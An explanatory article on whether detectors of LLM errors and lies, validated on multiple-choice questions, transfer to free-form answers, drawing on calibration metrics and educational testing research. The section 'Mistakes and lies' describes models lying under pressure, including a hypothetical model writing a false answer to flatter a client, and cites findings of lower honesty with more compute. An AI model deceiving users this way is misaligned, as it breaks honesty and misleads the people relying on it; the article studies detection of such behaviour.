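# Do error detectors validated on multiple-choice answers work on free-form text?

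## What a detector is, and what it means for one to transfer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, state false things as fluently as true ones. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong or dishonest. A hospital might use one to hold back a doubtful dosage, and a company might use one to watch its AI agents for deception. A detector used in deployment like this is called a monitor.

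Researchers often test detectors on questions in a constrained format, where the permitted answers are listed in advance, as in multiple choice or true/false. Users mostly want free-form answers, which the model composes itself. A free-form answer is short-form if it gives one fact and long-form if it makes many claims. According to *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), open-ended question answering is the most common use of these models and the one that the usual measures of confidence fit worst. Detectors that did well on exam questions are therefore used on free-form answers, and the problem of transfer is whether they also do well there.

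### One question in four formats

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), uses "Who was the first president of the United States?" as a running example. The paper poses it with lettered options, as a true/false item and as an open question. The table also includes a long reply.

| Format | What the model gets | What it returns | What a detector has to work with |
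| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | The question and three lettered names: Obama, Washington, Michael Jackson | The letter B | One letter, plus the model's probability for each of the three |
| True/false | The question and a proposed answer, George Washington | "True" | One word, plus the probability of "true" against "false" |
| Short answer | The question alone | "Washington", or "George Washington", or a full sentence | A few words of the model's own, each with a probability |
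| Long reply | A request for an account of the early republic | Several paragraphs, one of which names the first president | Hundreds of words making many claims, some right and some wrong |

With lettered options, the probabilities cover every answer the model is allowed to give, so if it puts 0.9 on Washington, only 0.1 remains for the other two. Without the options, the model spreads the probability of the same answer over many phrasings. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a thought experiment in which a multiple-choice question gains an extra option that is a synonym of an existing one. The model should split its probability between the two, which makes each look less certain even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Longer answers also get lower probabilities, because every added word lowers the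 probability of the whole string. A probability of 0.3 therefore suggests an error when the answer is a letter, but may be normal for a correct answer written as a sentence.

In the true/false format, the test writer supplies the answer, whereas a monitor has to detect errors in the model's own answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs that models are worse at judging their own answers than other people's, perhaps because a model's own errors are answers it already rates as likely.

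Changing the format of an answer can change both the signal a detector reads and whether the answer is correct. In a long reply, the detector must first find the claim. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes it as an iconic city. Most of the evidence about correctness is at the word "Hartford", so a detector that reads only the end of the sentence misses much of it. A model can also give a different answer in a long reply. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes models that give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong when writing about his life.

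Educational researchers call two items stem-equivalent when they ask the same question, one with answer options and one without. They have long studied whether such pairs measure the same ability in people.

### How researchers build a detector

The first step is to ask the model a set of questions and collect its answers. The second is to label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. The labels apply only to that model, because another model would miss different questions.

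Detectors compute their scores in three main ways. Some use the model's output, such as the probability of the words, the agreement between repeated answers, or a confidence rating that the model generates. Others use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. A third group prompts a model, either the same one or another, to assess whether the answer is correct.

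Probes and fine-tuned judges both need training on labelled answers. Kapoor and colleagues drew roughly 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, graded the model's answers, and held back 2,000 to adjust the resulting probabilities. About a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods they tried. The next step is to pick a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer as bad. A common choice is the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is the share of bad answers caught minus the share of good answers wrongly flagged. The last step is to test the detector on answers that no earlier step used.

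The probe's weights, the threshold and the adjustment of the probabilities are all fitted on answers in some particular format. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the assumption behind such adjustments, which is that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Held-out multiple-choice questions satisfy that assumption for a detector fitted on multiple choice, but free-form answers generally do not.

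### Five answers, scored by hand

Suppose a detector gives five multiple-choice answers the following probabilities of being wrong.

| Answer | Detector's score | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.7 | right |
| 3 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.2 | right |
| 5 | 0.1 | right |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Answer 1 scores higher than all three right answers, and answer 3 scores higher than answers 4 and 5 but lower than answer 2. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Orgad and colleagues tested detectors on trivia answers from a small open model, Mistral-7b-instruct. Using the lowest word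 probability in the answer as the score gave an AUROC of 0.63, asking the model about its own answer gave 0.66, and a probe on the exact answer words gave 0.85.

AUROC depends on order alone. Halve all five scores and it stays at 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example Guo and colleagues give, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the disagreement. Sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of errors, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

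ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share wrong in bin m − mean score in bin m|

Suppose we split the scores into two bins at 0.5. The lower bin holds answers 4 and 5, which have a mean score of 0.15 and no errors, so the gap is 0.15. The upper bin holds the other three answers, which have a mean score of 0.733 and an error rate of 0.667 (two of three), so the gap is 0.067. Weighting the gaps by 2/5 and 3/5 and adding them gives an ECE of 0.10.

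With five equal bins instead of two, the same answers give an ECE of 0.30. Five answers is a very small sample, but the choice of bins affects ECE in larger samples too, and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns about this for its own ten-bin estimates. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. The 11 models they tested had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

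At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags answers 1, 2 and 3, which include both of the wrong answers and one of the three right ones.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking either. A detector that gave all of these answers a score of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero, because two in five are wrong. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would be useless for deciding which answer to check.

### Three kinds of transfer

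Now suppose we remove the options and the model gets the same questions right and wrong as before. The detector's scores all rise, to 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.91. This would happen if the detector used the improbability of the answer string, because free-form strings are longer and so usually less probable.

| | Options listed | Options removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.10 | 0.55 |
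| Wrong answers caught at threshold 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Right answers flagged at threshold 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The ranking has transferred perfectly. The probabilities are no longer calibrated, because the average score is 0.95 while the share of errors is still 0.4. The threshold no longer gives the same error rates, because every answer is now flagged. Moving it to 0.95 would restore the old behaviour exactly, but finding that value requires labelled free-form answers. Reporting only AUROC would make the transfer look completely successful, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

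Probabilities can also fail while the threshold holds. If free-form questions are simply harder, so that more answers are wrong but right and wrong answers each keep their old spread of scores, the detector will catch and flag the same shares as before while its stated probabilities run too low. (The share of wrong answers also decides how many alarms are false, a matter for the choice of threshold.)

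Medical researchers have long known this distinction. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart-disease risk with nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% risk threshold, one model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selects 206 because it overestimates risk.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) provide the clearest case for language models in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and one wrong option, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. A probe on the open model Llama-3-8B, trained on the textbook style, had an AUROC of 0.81 on that style and between 0.68 and 0.73 on the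 other three, so it still ranked answers better than chance, but less accurately. The best threshold was 0.64 for the textbook style, 0.97 for patient, 1.00 for clinical note and 0.04 for colloquial. Across all four models and styles, the raw scores had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341.

The best threshold varies widely, but using a fixed one often loses little accuracy. Many of the probe's scores are close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change in the data can move the best threshold a long way. For Llama-3-8B, a fixed threshold of 0.5 was only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The loss was larger for the smaller Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 53.5%. Guessing gets 50% on that test set, so the fixed threshold lost most of the improvement over guessing that the probe's ranking allowed.

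Ranking can also fail. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.60, even though both the original exam and the new one were multiple choice. A detector that works on an exam but fails on free-form text may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to the options. Only a comparison that uses the same questions in both formats can show whether removing the options caused the failure.

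Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar split in 2022. They trained a large model, using only trivia questions, to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. The predictions ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864), but the probabilities it gave for arithmetic were inaccurate, mostly too low. On a word-prediction task the AUROC was 0.606. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tested whether thresholds transfer, choosing each threshold on one question-answering dataset and applying it unchanged to three others. Over 96 transfers, the best method averaged only 69% balanced accuracy (accuracy with right and wrong answers weighted equally, so that guessing scores 50%).

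### Mistakes and lies

Everything so far concerns error detection, which means distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the model believes. Lie detection means distinguishing answers that match the model's belief from answers that contradict it. Attributing beliefs to a language model is contentious, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes belief testable by defining it as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. A lie is then a statement that differs from that belief and is made with the intent that somebody accept it as true.

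Suppose a model always answers Sydney when asked neutrally and repeatedly for the capital of Australia. If it then names Sydney as the capital in a travel guide, it has made a sincere mistake, which an error detector should flag and a lie detector should not. Suppose a second model answers Canberra every time it is asked, but writes Sydney in a brochure because its instructions reward flattering a client in Sydney. This is a lie as well as an error, so both detectors should flag it. If a model that believes the capital is Sydney writes Canberra under pressure, its statement is true but still a lie, so only the lie detector should flag it.

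Detecting errors and detecting lies require different labels. An answer key is enough to label an error, but labeling a lie requires a separate measurement of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues measure belief by asking the neutral question three times and discarding inconsistent answers. They complain that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy instead. Testers would say these benchmarks measure the wrong construct, meaning the wrong ability or trait. The difference matters because, across 27 models, more training compute was correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty under pressure (−0.60). An ordinary multiple-choice exam gives a model no reason to deceive anyone, so doing well on one shows that a detector can find mistakes but leaves open whether it can find lies.

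### Why tests list the answers

Constrained formats are attractive because they simplify grading. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes marking multiple choice as "fast, objective, and easy to automate". A free-form question has an open-ended set of correct answers, because people can paraphrase almost anything. Listing the options reduces that set to one letter. But scores then depend on the options and the marking rules as well as on knowledge. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) traces this concern through several earlier studies.

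Grading errors can badly distort a detector's measured performance. In the five-answer example, the detector rightly gave answer 5 the lowest score. If the grader fails to recognise that answer as a correct paraphrase and marks it wrong, this single error lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.50, which is chance level.

This justification for multiple choice has weakened. Chandak and colleagues gave models the questions without options and had a second model check each reply against the reference answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a checker with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with rule-based grading of the free-form answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed at 0.26. The method cost no more than multiple choice. They add that it would have worked much less well two years earlier,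 which helps explain why so much of the evidence on detectors comes from questions with listed answers. The method also needs a question specific enough to have one reference answer, and there is no such answer for a long reply that makes thirty claims.

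## What educational testing found about multiple-choice and free-response items

Examination boards, like AI researchers, use multiple choice because it is cheap to mark. The boards have long faced the objection that a student who can pick the right answer from a list might be unable to produce it. Testers call questions that require students to produce the answer free-response or constructed-response items. In *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods*, Messick (1991) asks whether scores from two formats have enough in common to be interpreted as measures of the same construct. For most school subjects, they come close to meeting this standard. This is only limited encouragement for anyone who has validated a detector on multiple choice, because the testers compared students' total scores, whereas a detector has to find individual wrong answers.

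### How testers compare two formats

Students who take two tests on the same material in the same format, but with different questions, won't get identical scores, because of guessing, tiredness, uneven marking and luck with the questions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such accidents. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80, their scores will correlate at about 0.80 at most, even if they measure exactly the same ability. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.) If a multiple-choice test and a free-response test had those reliabilities, a correlation of 0.76 between them would be close to the maximum, and they could be measuring nearly the same ability.

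Testers therefore divide the observed correlation by the highest value that the reliabilities allow:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between the tests, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. In the example, the corrected correlation is 0.76 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.95, so most of the apparent disagreement between the formats was measurement error.

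The formula assumes that each score is a true score plus a random error unrelated to anything else. These errors increase the variance of scores on each test, but on average they add nothing to the covariance, which is the numerator of a correlation, so only the denominator needs correcting. The formula includes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities because the variance of the true scores on each test is the reliability times the variance of the observed scores.

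The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities. The same observed correlation of 0.76 would give 0.84 with reliabilities of 0.90, and 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation, with reliabilities of 0.70. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, a technical note for test developers, recommends reporting such values as 1.0 and treating them as a sign that the measurement errors were not random. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026) criticises the standard interval for corrected correlations because it treats the reliabilities as known constants, although they are estimates too. Published corrected correlations may therefore look more precise than they are.

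The corrected correlation of 0.95 describes ideal tests without noise. Someone predicting a student's free-response score from a real multiple-choice score still has to rely on the uncorrected correlation of 0.76.

Factor analysis uses scores on individual items, or small groups of them, instead of total scores. The researcher assumes that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the correlations between items. In a one-factor model, a single ability underlies every item. In a two-factor model, one ability underlies the multiple-choice items and another underlies the free-response items, and the two may correlate. If the second factor hardly improves the fit, or if the two factors correlate at almost 1, one ability is enough to explain the correlations. In a bi-factor model, every item depends on a general ability and on a second ability specific to its format, which is uncorrelated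 with the general one.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between tests of at least two abilities in at least two formats. Here are three entries from a made-up example.

| Pair of tests | Same ability? | Same format? | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths multiple choice and maths free response | Yes | No | 0.75 |
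| Maths multiple choice and reading multiple choice | No | Yes | 0.45 |
| Maths multiple choice and reading free response | No | No | 0.40 |

Tests of the same ability should correlate highly even when the format differs, and much more than tests of different abilities do. Both conditions hold here. The difference between 0.45 and 0.40 is the effect of sharing a format. If the two multiple-choice tests had correlated at 0.70, a tester would suspect that both were partly measuring how good students are at multiple choice.

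### What the comparisons found

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, put two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items into three formats each: free response, standard multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they know to be wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. They hypothesized that tests with the same content measure the same attribute, allowing for differences in scale and amount of error. They rejected this hypothesis for only two comparisons, both in verbal comprehension, where the free-response version differed from each of the two multiple-choice versions.

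Traub and Fisher also used factor analysis to look for an effect of format itself. They found five factors. The two major ones were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and only one of the other three looked even weakly like a format factor. They had also tested the students on following directions, recall and recognition memory, and risk-taking, presumably to explain why some students do better in one format than another, but these scores did not correlate with the minor factors as expected. The cause of the difference in verbal comprehension therefore remained unclear. With only 199 students, the study could also easily have missed a small difference in mathematics.

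Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990) found evidence that the two formats are equivalent even in computer science, where free response usually means writing a program. Their paper, *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, studied the Advanced Placement computer science exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. They tested a model with a separate factor for each format, but a single factor fitted best in each of two random halves of the sample. They suggested that the two formats may call on overlapping processes, or that a one-year course may give students too little opportunity to become better at one skill than at the other.

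If two skills correlate because students learned them together from the same teacher, the correlation partly reflects the teaching. Language models acquire their abilities very differently, so the abilities to choose an answer and to produce it may not be as closely tied in a model as they are in students.

Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, reexamined the computer science exam and added a chemistry exam. They concluded that the free-response sections measure the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections "for the most part". However, a student's result on one free-response item helped to predict the result on another, even after allowing for proficiency. This effect, which testers call local dependence, was statistically significant but fairly small. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability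 and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, cite the study as support for a single factor, while Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, cite it as evidence of more than one. Both readings seem fair, since there is a second factor but it is small.

Thissen and Wainer objected to free response on the more practical grounds that it measures little in the time it takes. Thissen, Wainer and Lukhele (1994), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, examined the results of 18,462 students on the chemistry exam. Schult and Sparfeldt report that the multiple-choice items yielded 8 to 19 times as much information per minute of testing as the free-response items. Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, report a more surprising finding from this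 work, that multiple-choice scores correlated better with free-response scores than free-response scores did with each other.

The correction formula shows how this can happen. If the two sections measure exactly the same ability, with a reliability of 0.90 for multiple choice and 0.60 for free response, they will correlate at √(0.90 × 0.60), or 0.73. Two versions of the free-response section will correlate at only 0.60. Hollingworth and colleagues mention hand marking as one explanation for the low reliability of free-response sections.

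Hollingworth and colleagues quote Rodriguez's answer to whether multiple-choice and free-response items measure the same thing: "They do if we write them to do so." Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis, *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, pooled correlations from earlier studies. According to Schult and Sparfeldt, the average correlation was especially high, close to 1, for stem-equivalent items. They found more varied results in other work. Where a two-factor model fit better than a one-factor model, the correlation between the factors ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 in one study and was at least 0.94 in another.

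Schult and Sparfeldt's own data come from two international tests of fourth-graders, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. They scored each child separately on the multiple-choice and free-response questions. These questions were not stem-equivalent, which makes the comparison tougher. Among German children, for whom they also had school grades, the two scores correlated at 0.62 in reading (7,581 children) and 0.61 in mathematics (5,111 children).

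Those correlations look low partly because they are not corrected for measurement error and each child answered only about a dozen questions in each format. The study also allows a direct check on how much noise lowers them. Schult and Sparfeldt built two mixed scales for each subject, each containing half of the multiple-choice items and half of the free-response items, with no item in both. The two mixed scales correlated at 0.67 in reading and 0.62 in mathematics, which is only 0.05 and 0.01 higher than the correlations between the multiple-choice and free-response scales.

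The two formats also predicted school grades about equally well. In reading, the correlation with grades was 0.50 for multiple choice and 0.52 for free response, and in mathematics it was 0.55 and 0.53. Schult and Sparfeldt caution that the developers of such tests aim for a single scale and often drop items that fit it badly. That would remove some of the questions on which the formats differ most, so the true difference may be larger.

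Hollingworth and colleagues tried to avoid making the formats artificially alike in their tests of Ohio children in grades 3 to 8, so they resisted writing open questions that could just as easily have been multiple choice. One reading item asked third-graders to fill in a Venn diagram comparing two passages about squirrels. A statistical check for a second dimension, run on 3,918 students, found none at any grade in reading or mathematics. But they acknowledge that the check had too little power with around 20 items and two abilities correlated at 0.7, so it could have missed a substantial difference. Some of the tests were also very noisy. In fourth-grade mathematics, the reliabilities were 0.32 for multiple choice and 0.67 for open questions, so correcting for unreliability would have raised any observed correlation above 0.46 to more than 1.

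### Where the formats diverge

Wang and colleagues obtained corrected correlations for ten Advanced Placement exam papers in six subjects from the College Board, which runs the exams. Most of the samples had 20,000 students.

| Exam | Corrected correlation between formats |
| --- | --- |
| Physics B, 2008 | 0.96 |
| US History, 2010 | 0.91 |
| European History, 2008 and 2009 | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| World History, 2008 and 2009 | 0.91 and 0.89 |
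| English Language, 2009 and 2010 | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| English Literature, 2009 and 2010 | 0.77 and 0.78 |

The free-response part of the English exams consists of three essays. Students' true multiple-choice scores and true essay scores have a correlation of 0.77, so one accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other (0.77 squared). The remaining 41% or so of the variation in essay scores comes from something else, most likely writing ability.

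Wang and colleagues then used simulated students to test how much this affects the final grade. They compared how often a single-ability model and a bi-factor model put students in the correct grade. In Physics B, the bi-factor model was right 0.33 percentage points more often, a negligible gain. In English Literature, the gain was more than 4 points in both years. When the corrected correlation was above 0.90, treating the two formats as measuring one ability reduced grading accuracy very little.

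Some studies of university exams found weaker relationships between the two formats. Wang and colleagues cite two studies of information systems courses that found only a moderate relationship, and an economics study by Becker and Johnston that found very little and concluded that the formats "measure different dimensions of knowledge". Noisy marking, which the correction for reliability is meant to account for, could also have weakened these relationships.

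In his broader work on validity, Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test covers too little of the construct. For example, a multiple-choice writing test can have students choose the clearest of four sentences, but it can't have them organise an argument. Similarly, if an exam lists four possible explanations for a failed experiment, students only have to judge hypotheses, not generate them. Schult and Sparfeldt, drawing on textbooks for test writers, accept that multiple choice can measure understanding, application and analysis as well as memory, but they reserve combining ideas for free response.

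The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Multiple choice is vulnerable to guessing and to test-wiseness, which is skill at taking tests. Hollingworth and colleagues mention a 1974 study of ninth-graders in which multiple-choice items favoured test-wise students. In reading tests, the question and its options sometimes let a child work out the answer without relying on the passage.

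Free-response scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A mathematics question that requires a written explanation partly tests writing, and a fluent student can bluff. Students are also more likely to leave free-response questions blank. In the PIRLS data, only a quarter of the skipped or unfinished items were multiple choice, although the test had roughly equal numbers of both kinds. Schult and Sparfeldt counted such items as unsolved, so a child's free-response score depended partly on willingness to attempt an answer. It is therefore a mistake to treat free response as the true measure and multiple choice as a flawed substitute.

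Both threats apply when researchers validate a detector. A test that uses only lettered answers underrepresents the task because it includes no answers that are half right or hedged. The detector might also do well by using features of the option list that are unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. Moving to free-form text removes those features but introduces others, such as answer length.

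### Equal totals with different mistakes

Even a corrected correlation of exactly 1 would not show that a student makes the same mistakes in both formats. A student who answers ten stem-equivalent questions in each format could get the same number right in both but miss different questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
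| Multiple choice | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Free response | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

The student gets the same total in both formats but misses a different four questions in each. If each student in the class got the same total in both formats, the totals would correlate perfectly, no matter which questions each student missed.

Suppose someone uses the multiple-choice results to detect errors in the free-response answers, flagging the questions the student missed when the options were there. This would flag questions 1 to 4, all of which the student gets right in free response, and miss all four real errors. Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones makes 24 pairs. The detector rates the right answer as more suspect in 16 of these pairs and rates both answers the same in the other 8. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC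 is 4/24, or 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This example is extreme. If the student's mistakes fell at random in each format, we would expect 1.6 questions to be wrong in both (0.4 × 0.4 × 10). Real students' mistakes should overlap more, because someone who has never heard of a fact will usually miss it in both formats. But the equivalence studies provide little evidence about how large the overlap is.

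This is because a one-factor model normally assumes that once we know a student's ability, their result on one item doesn't help predict their result on another. If this holds exactly, a student with a 60% chance of getting each version of a question right will get both right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% of the time, and only one right the remaining 48% of the time. One ability could therefore explain both tests completely, with a corrected correlation of 1, even though this student's results differed on almost half of the questions.

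Any extra agreement between the two versions of a question would be local dependence, like that found by Thissen and colleagues among free-response items, and would be a departure from the one-factor model. A good fit for that model is therefore no evidence that students miss the same questions in both formats. An experiment that gives each student only one version of each question can't measure this overlap.

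Another difference is that an equivalence study compares many people, because an examination board wants to know which students are stronger, while a detector usually has to pick out the wrong answers of one language model. The closest equivalent to the educational result would be a finding that 30 language models rank in the same order on a multiple-choice exam and on its free-form version. That would be a good reason to rank models by multiple choice, but a detector could still fail on every one of those models.

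A comparison across questions would be closer to what a detector needs. For each question, a researcher could calculate the share of students who answer correctly in each format, then correlate the shares across questions. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* covers this case too, using item reliability in place of test reliability. A high correlation would mean that the same questions are hard in both formats. But each share is still an average over students, and the students who miss one question can differ from those who miss another of equal difficulty.

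The study that comes closest to examining individual mistakes is Birenbaum and Tatsuoka's 1987 study of eighth-graders' fraction arithmetic. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, they conceded that the two formats did not measure the construct differently, but argued that the open answers gave them a unique insight into students' misconceptions. For example, some students add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. An open question reveals this mistake. A multiple-choice version produces the same error if 2/5 is among the options. Otherwise, the student has to try something else and may end up with the right answer. Whether an error appears in both formats can therefore depend on which wrong answers the test writer thought of. Briggs and colleagues have since worked on multiple-choice items whose wrong options match common misconceptions, which should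 make the errors more comparable.

### Same ranking, different difficulty

A high correlation can also occur when one format is much harder than the other. Suppose four students score 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 on multiple choice, and 6, 5, 4 and 3 on free response. The correlation is 1 because every student drops by three points. But the share of wrong answers rises from 25% to 55%, so probabilities of error that were right on average for multiple choice would be 30 percentage points too low on average for free response.

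The difference in difficulty between the two formats varies. Schult and Sparfeldt found that multiple-choice items in PIRLS were easier than free-response items by a third of a standard deviation, but found no significant difference in TIMSS. These tests used different questions in each format, so the results also reflect what the test writers chose to ask. Studies that use the same question stems in both formats are more informative. Schult and Sparfeldt cite two, one on language and one on economics, as evidence that multiple-choice items tend to be easier than their free-response equivalents.

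Guessing accounts for some of this. A student who knows six answers out of ten and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score seven on average. If a detector gives a lucky guess a high probability of being wrong, it has correctly picked up that the student doesn't know the answer, but it loses credit in validation because the answer key marks the guess as right. Blind guesses rarely succeed in free response, so this penalty mostly disappears. A detector that is sensitive to ignorance could therefore do better on free-response items than its multiple-choice results suggest.

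Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Behuniak and others compared multiple-choice and free-response mathematics items with equivalent stems. The free-response versions were harder, but item discrimination, or how sharply an item separates strong students from weak ones, did not differ significantly. This resembles a detector whose ranking transfers while its probabilities do not. If removing the options made every question harder by the same amount, a single adjustment might be enough to correct the probabilities. But in a similar comparison in economics, by Chan and Kennedy, the free-response version was significantly harder for only some of the questions, which suggests that the correction is less simple.

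## How people's confidence changes between choosing and recalling

The studies of exam formats compared students' total scores. Memory researchers have often also asked people how sure they are of each answer. These ratings are the closest human counterpart to an error detector, because someone who is only 20% sure of an answer thinks it is probably wrong.

In this research, recall means producing an answer from memory, and recognition means choosing it from a list, as in multiple choice. Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012), in *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, note that most work on confidence and accuracy has used recognition tests, although recall is closer to what investigators ask of real witnesses. Researchers also tend to test error detectors on multiple-choice answers.

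Calibration means the same here as it does for detectors. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and the share correct, which is the ECE calculation under another name. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, so it corresponds to ranking. A common measure of it is the gamma correlation. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, drop the ties, and compute

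gamma = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / (pairs ranked correctly + pairs ranked wrongly)

A detector that ranks five of six pairs correctly has a gamma of 4/6, or 0.67, and an AUROC of 0.83. When there are no ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

### Choosing an answer and being free to decline

In *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) tried to explain a contradiction in memory research. Eyewitness researchers trusted free accounts more than answers to multiple-choice questions, but laboratory researchers had long found that people are better at recognizing answers than at recalling them.

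Part of the explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Suppose five people enter a bar and a witness names three of them, all correctly. Her accuracy is 60% per question asked, because she missed two people, but 100% per answer given. Laboratory researchers mostly used accuracy per question, and eyewitness researchers cared more about accuracy per answer. The two measures can differ only if the witness is free to stay silent.

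Recall tests usually let people leave questions blank, and multiple-choice tests usually don't. An ordinary comparison of the formats therefore changes both whether people select or produce an answer and whether they may decline to give one. Koriat and Goldsmith separated these effects by giving 60 general-knowledge questions to 89 students in four groups. Two groups chose from five options and two produced their own answers. In each format, one group had to answer every question and the other could leave blanks. Students won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer on a random sample of 15 questions. In a later experiment, 56 other students could leave blanks but lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer.

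| Format | Could students decline? | Correct per question asked | Correct per answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | No | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Recall | Yes | 47.8% | 76.6% |
| Recall | Yes, and one error lost everything | 36.3% | 90.1% |
| Multiple choice | No | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Multiple choice | Yes | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Multiple choice | Yes, and one error lost everything | 46.4% | 92.7% |

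Researchers usually compare recall tests that allow blanks with multiple-choice tests that don't. Multiple choice then looks more accurate per question asked (67.0% against 47.8%) and less accurate per answer given (67.0% against 76.6%). But when both groups could decline to answer, their accuracy per answer was practically identical. The advantage that eyewitness researchers had attributed to recall came from the freedom not to answer. The harsher penalty raised accuracy per answer but lowered it per question, because students withheld more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

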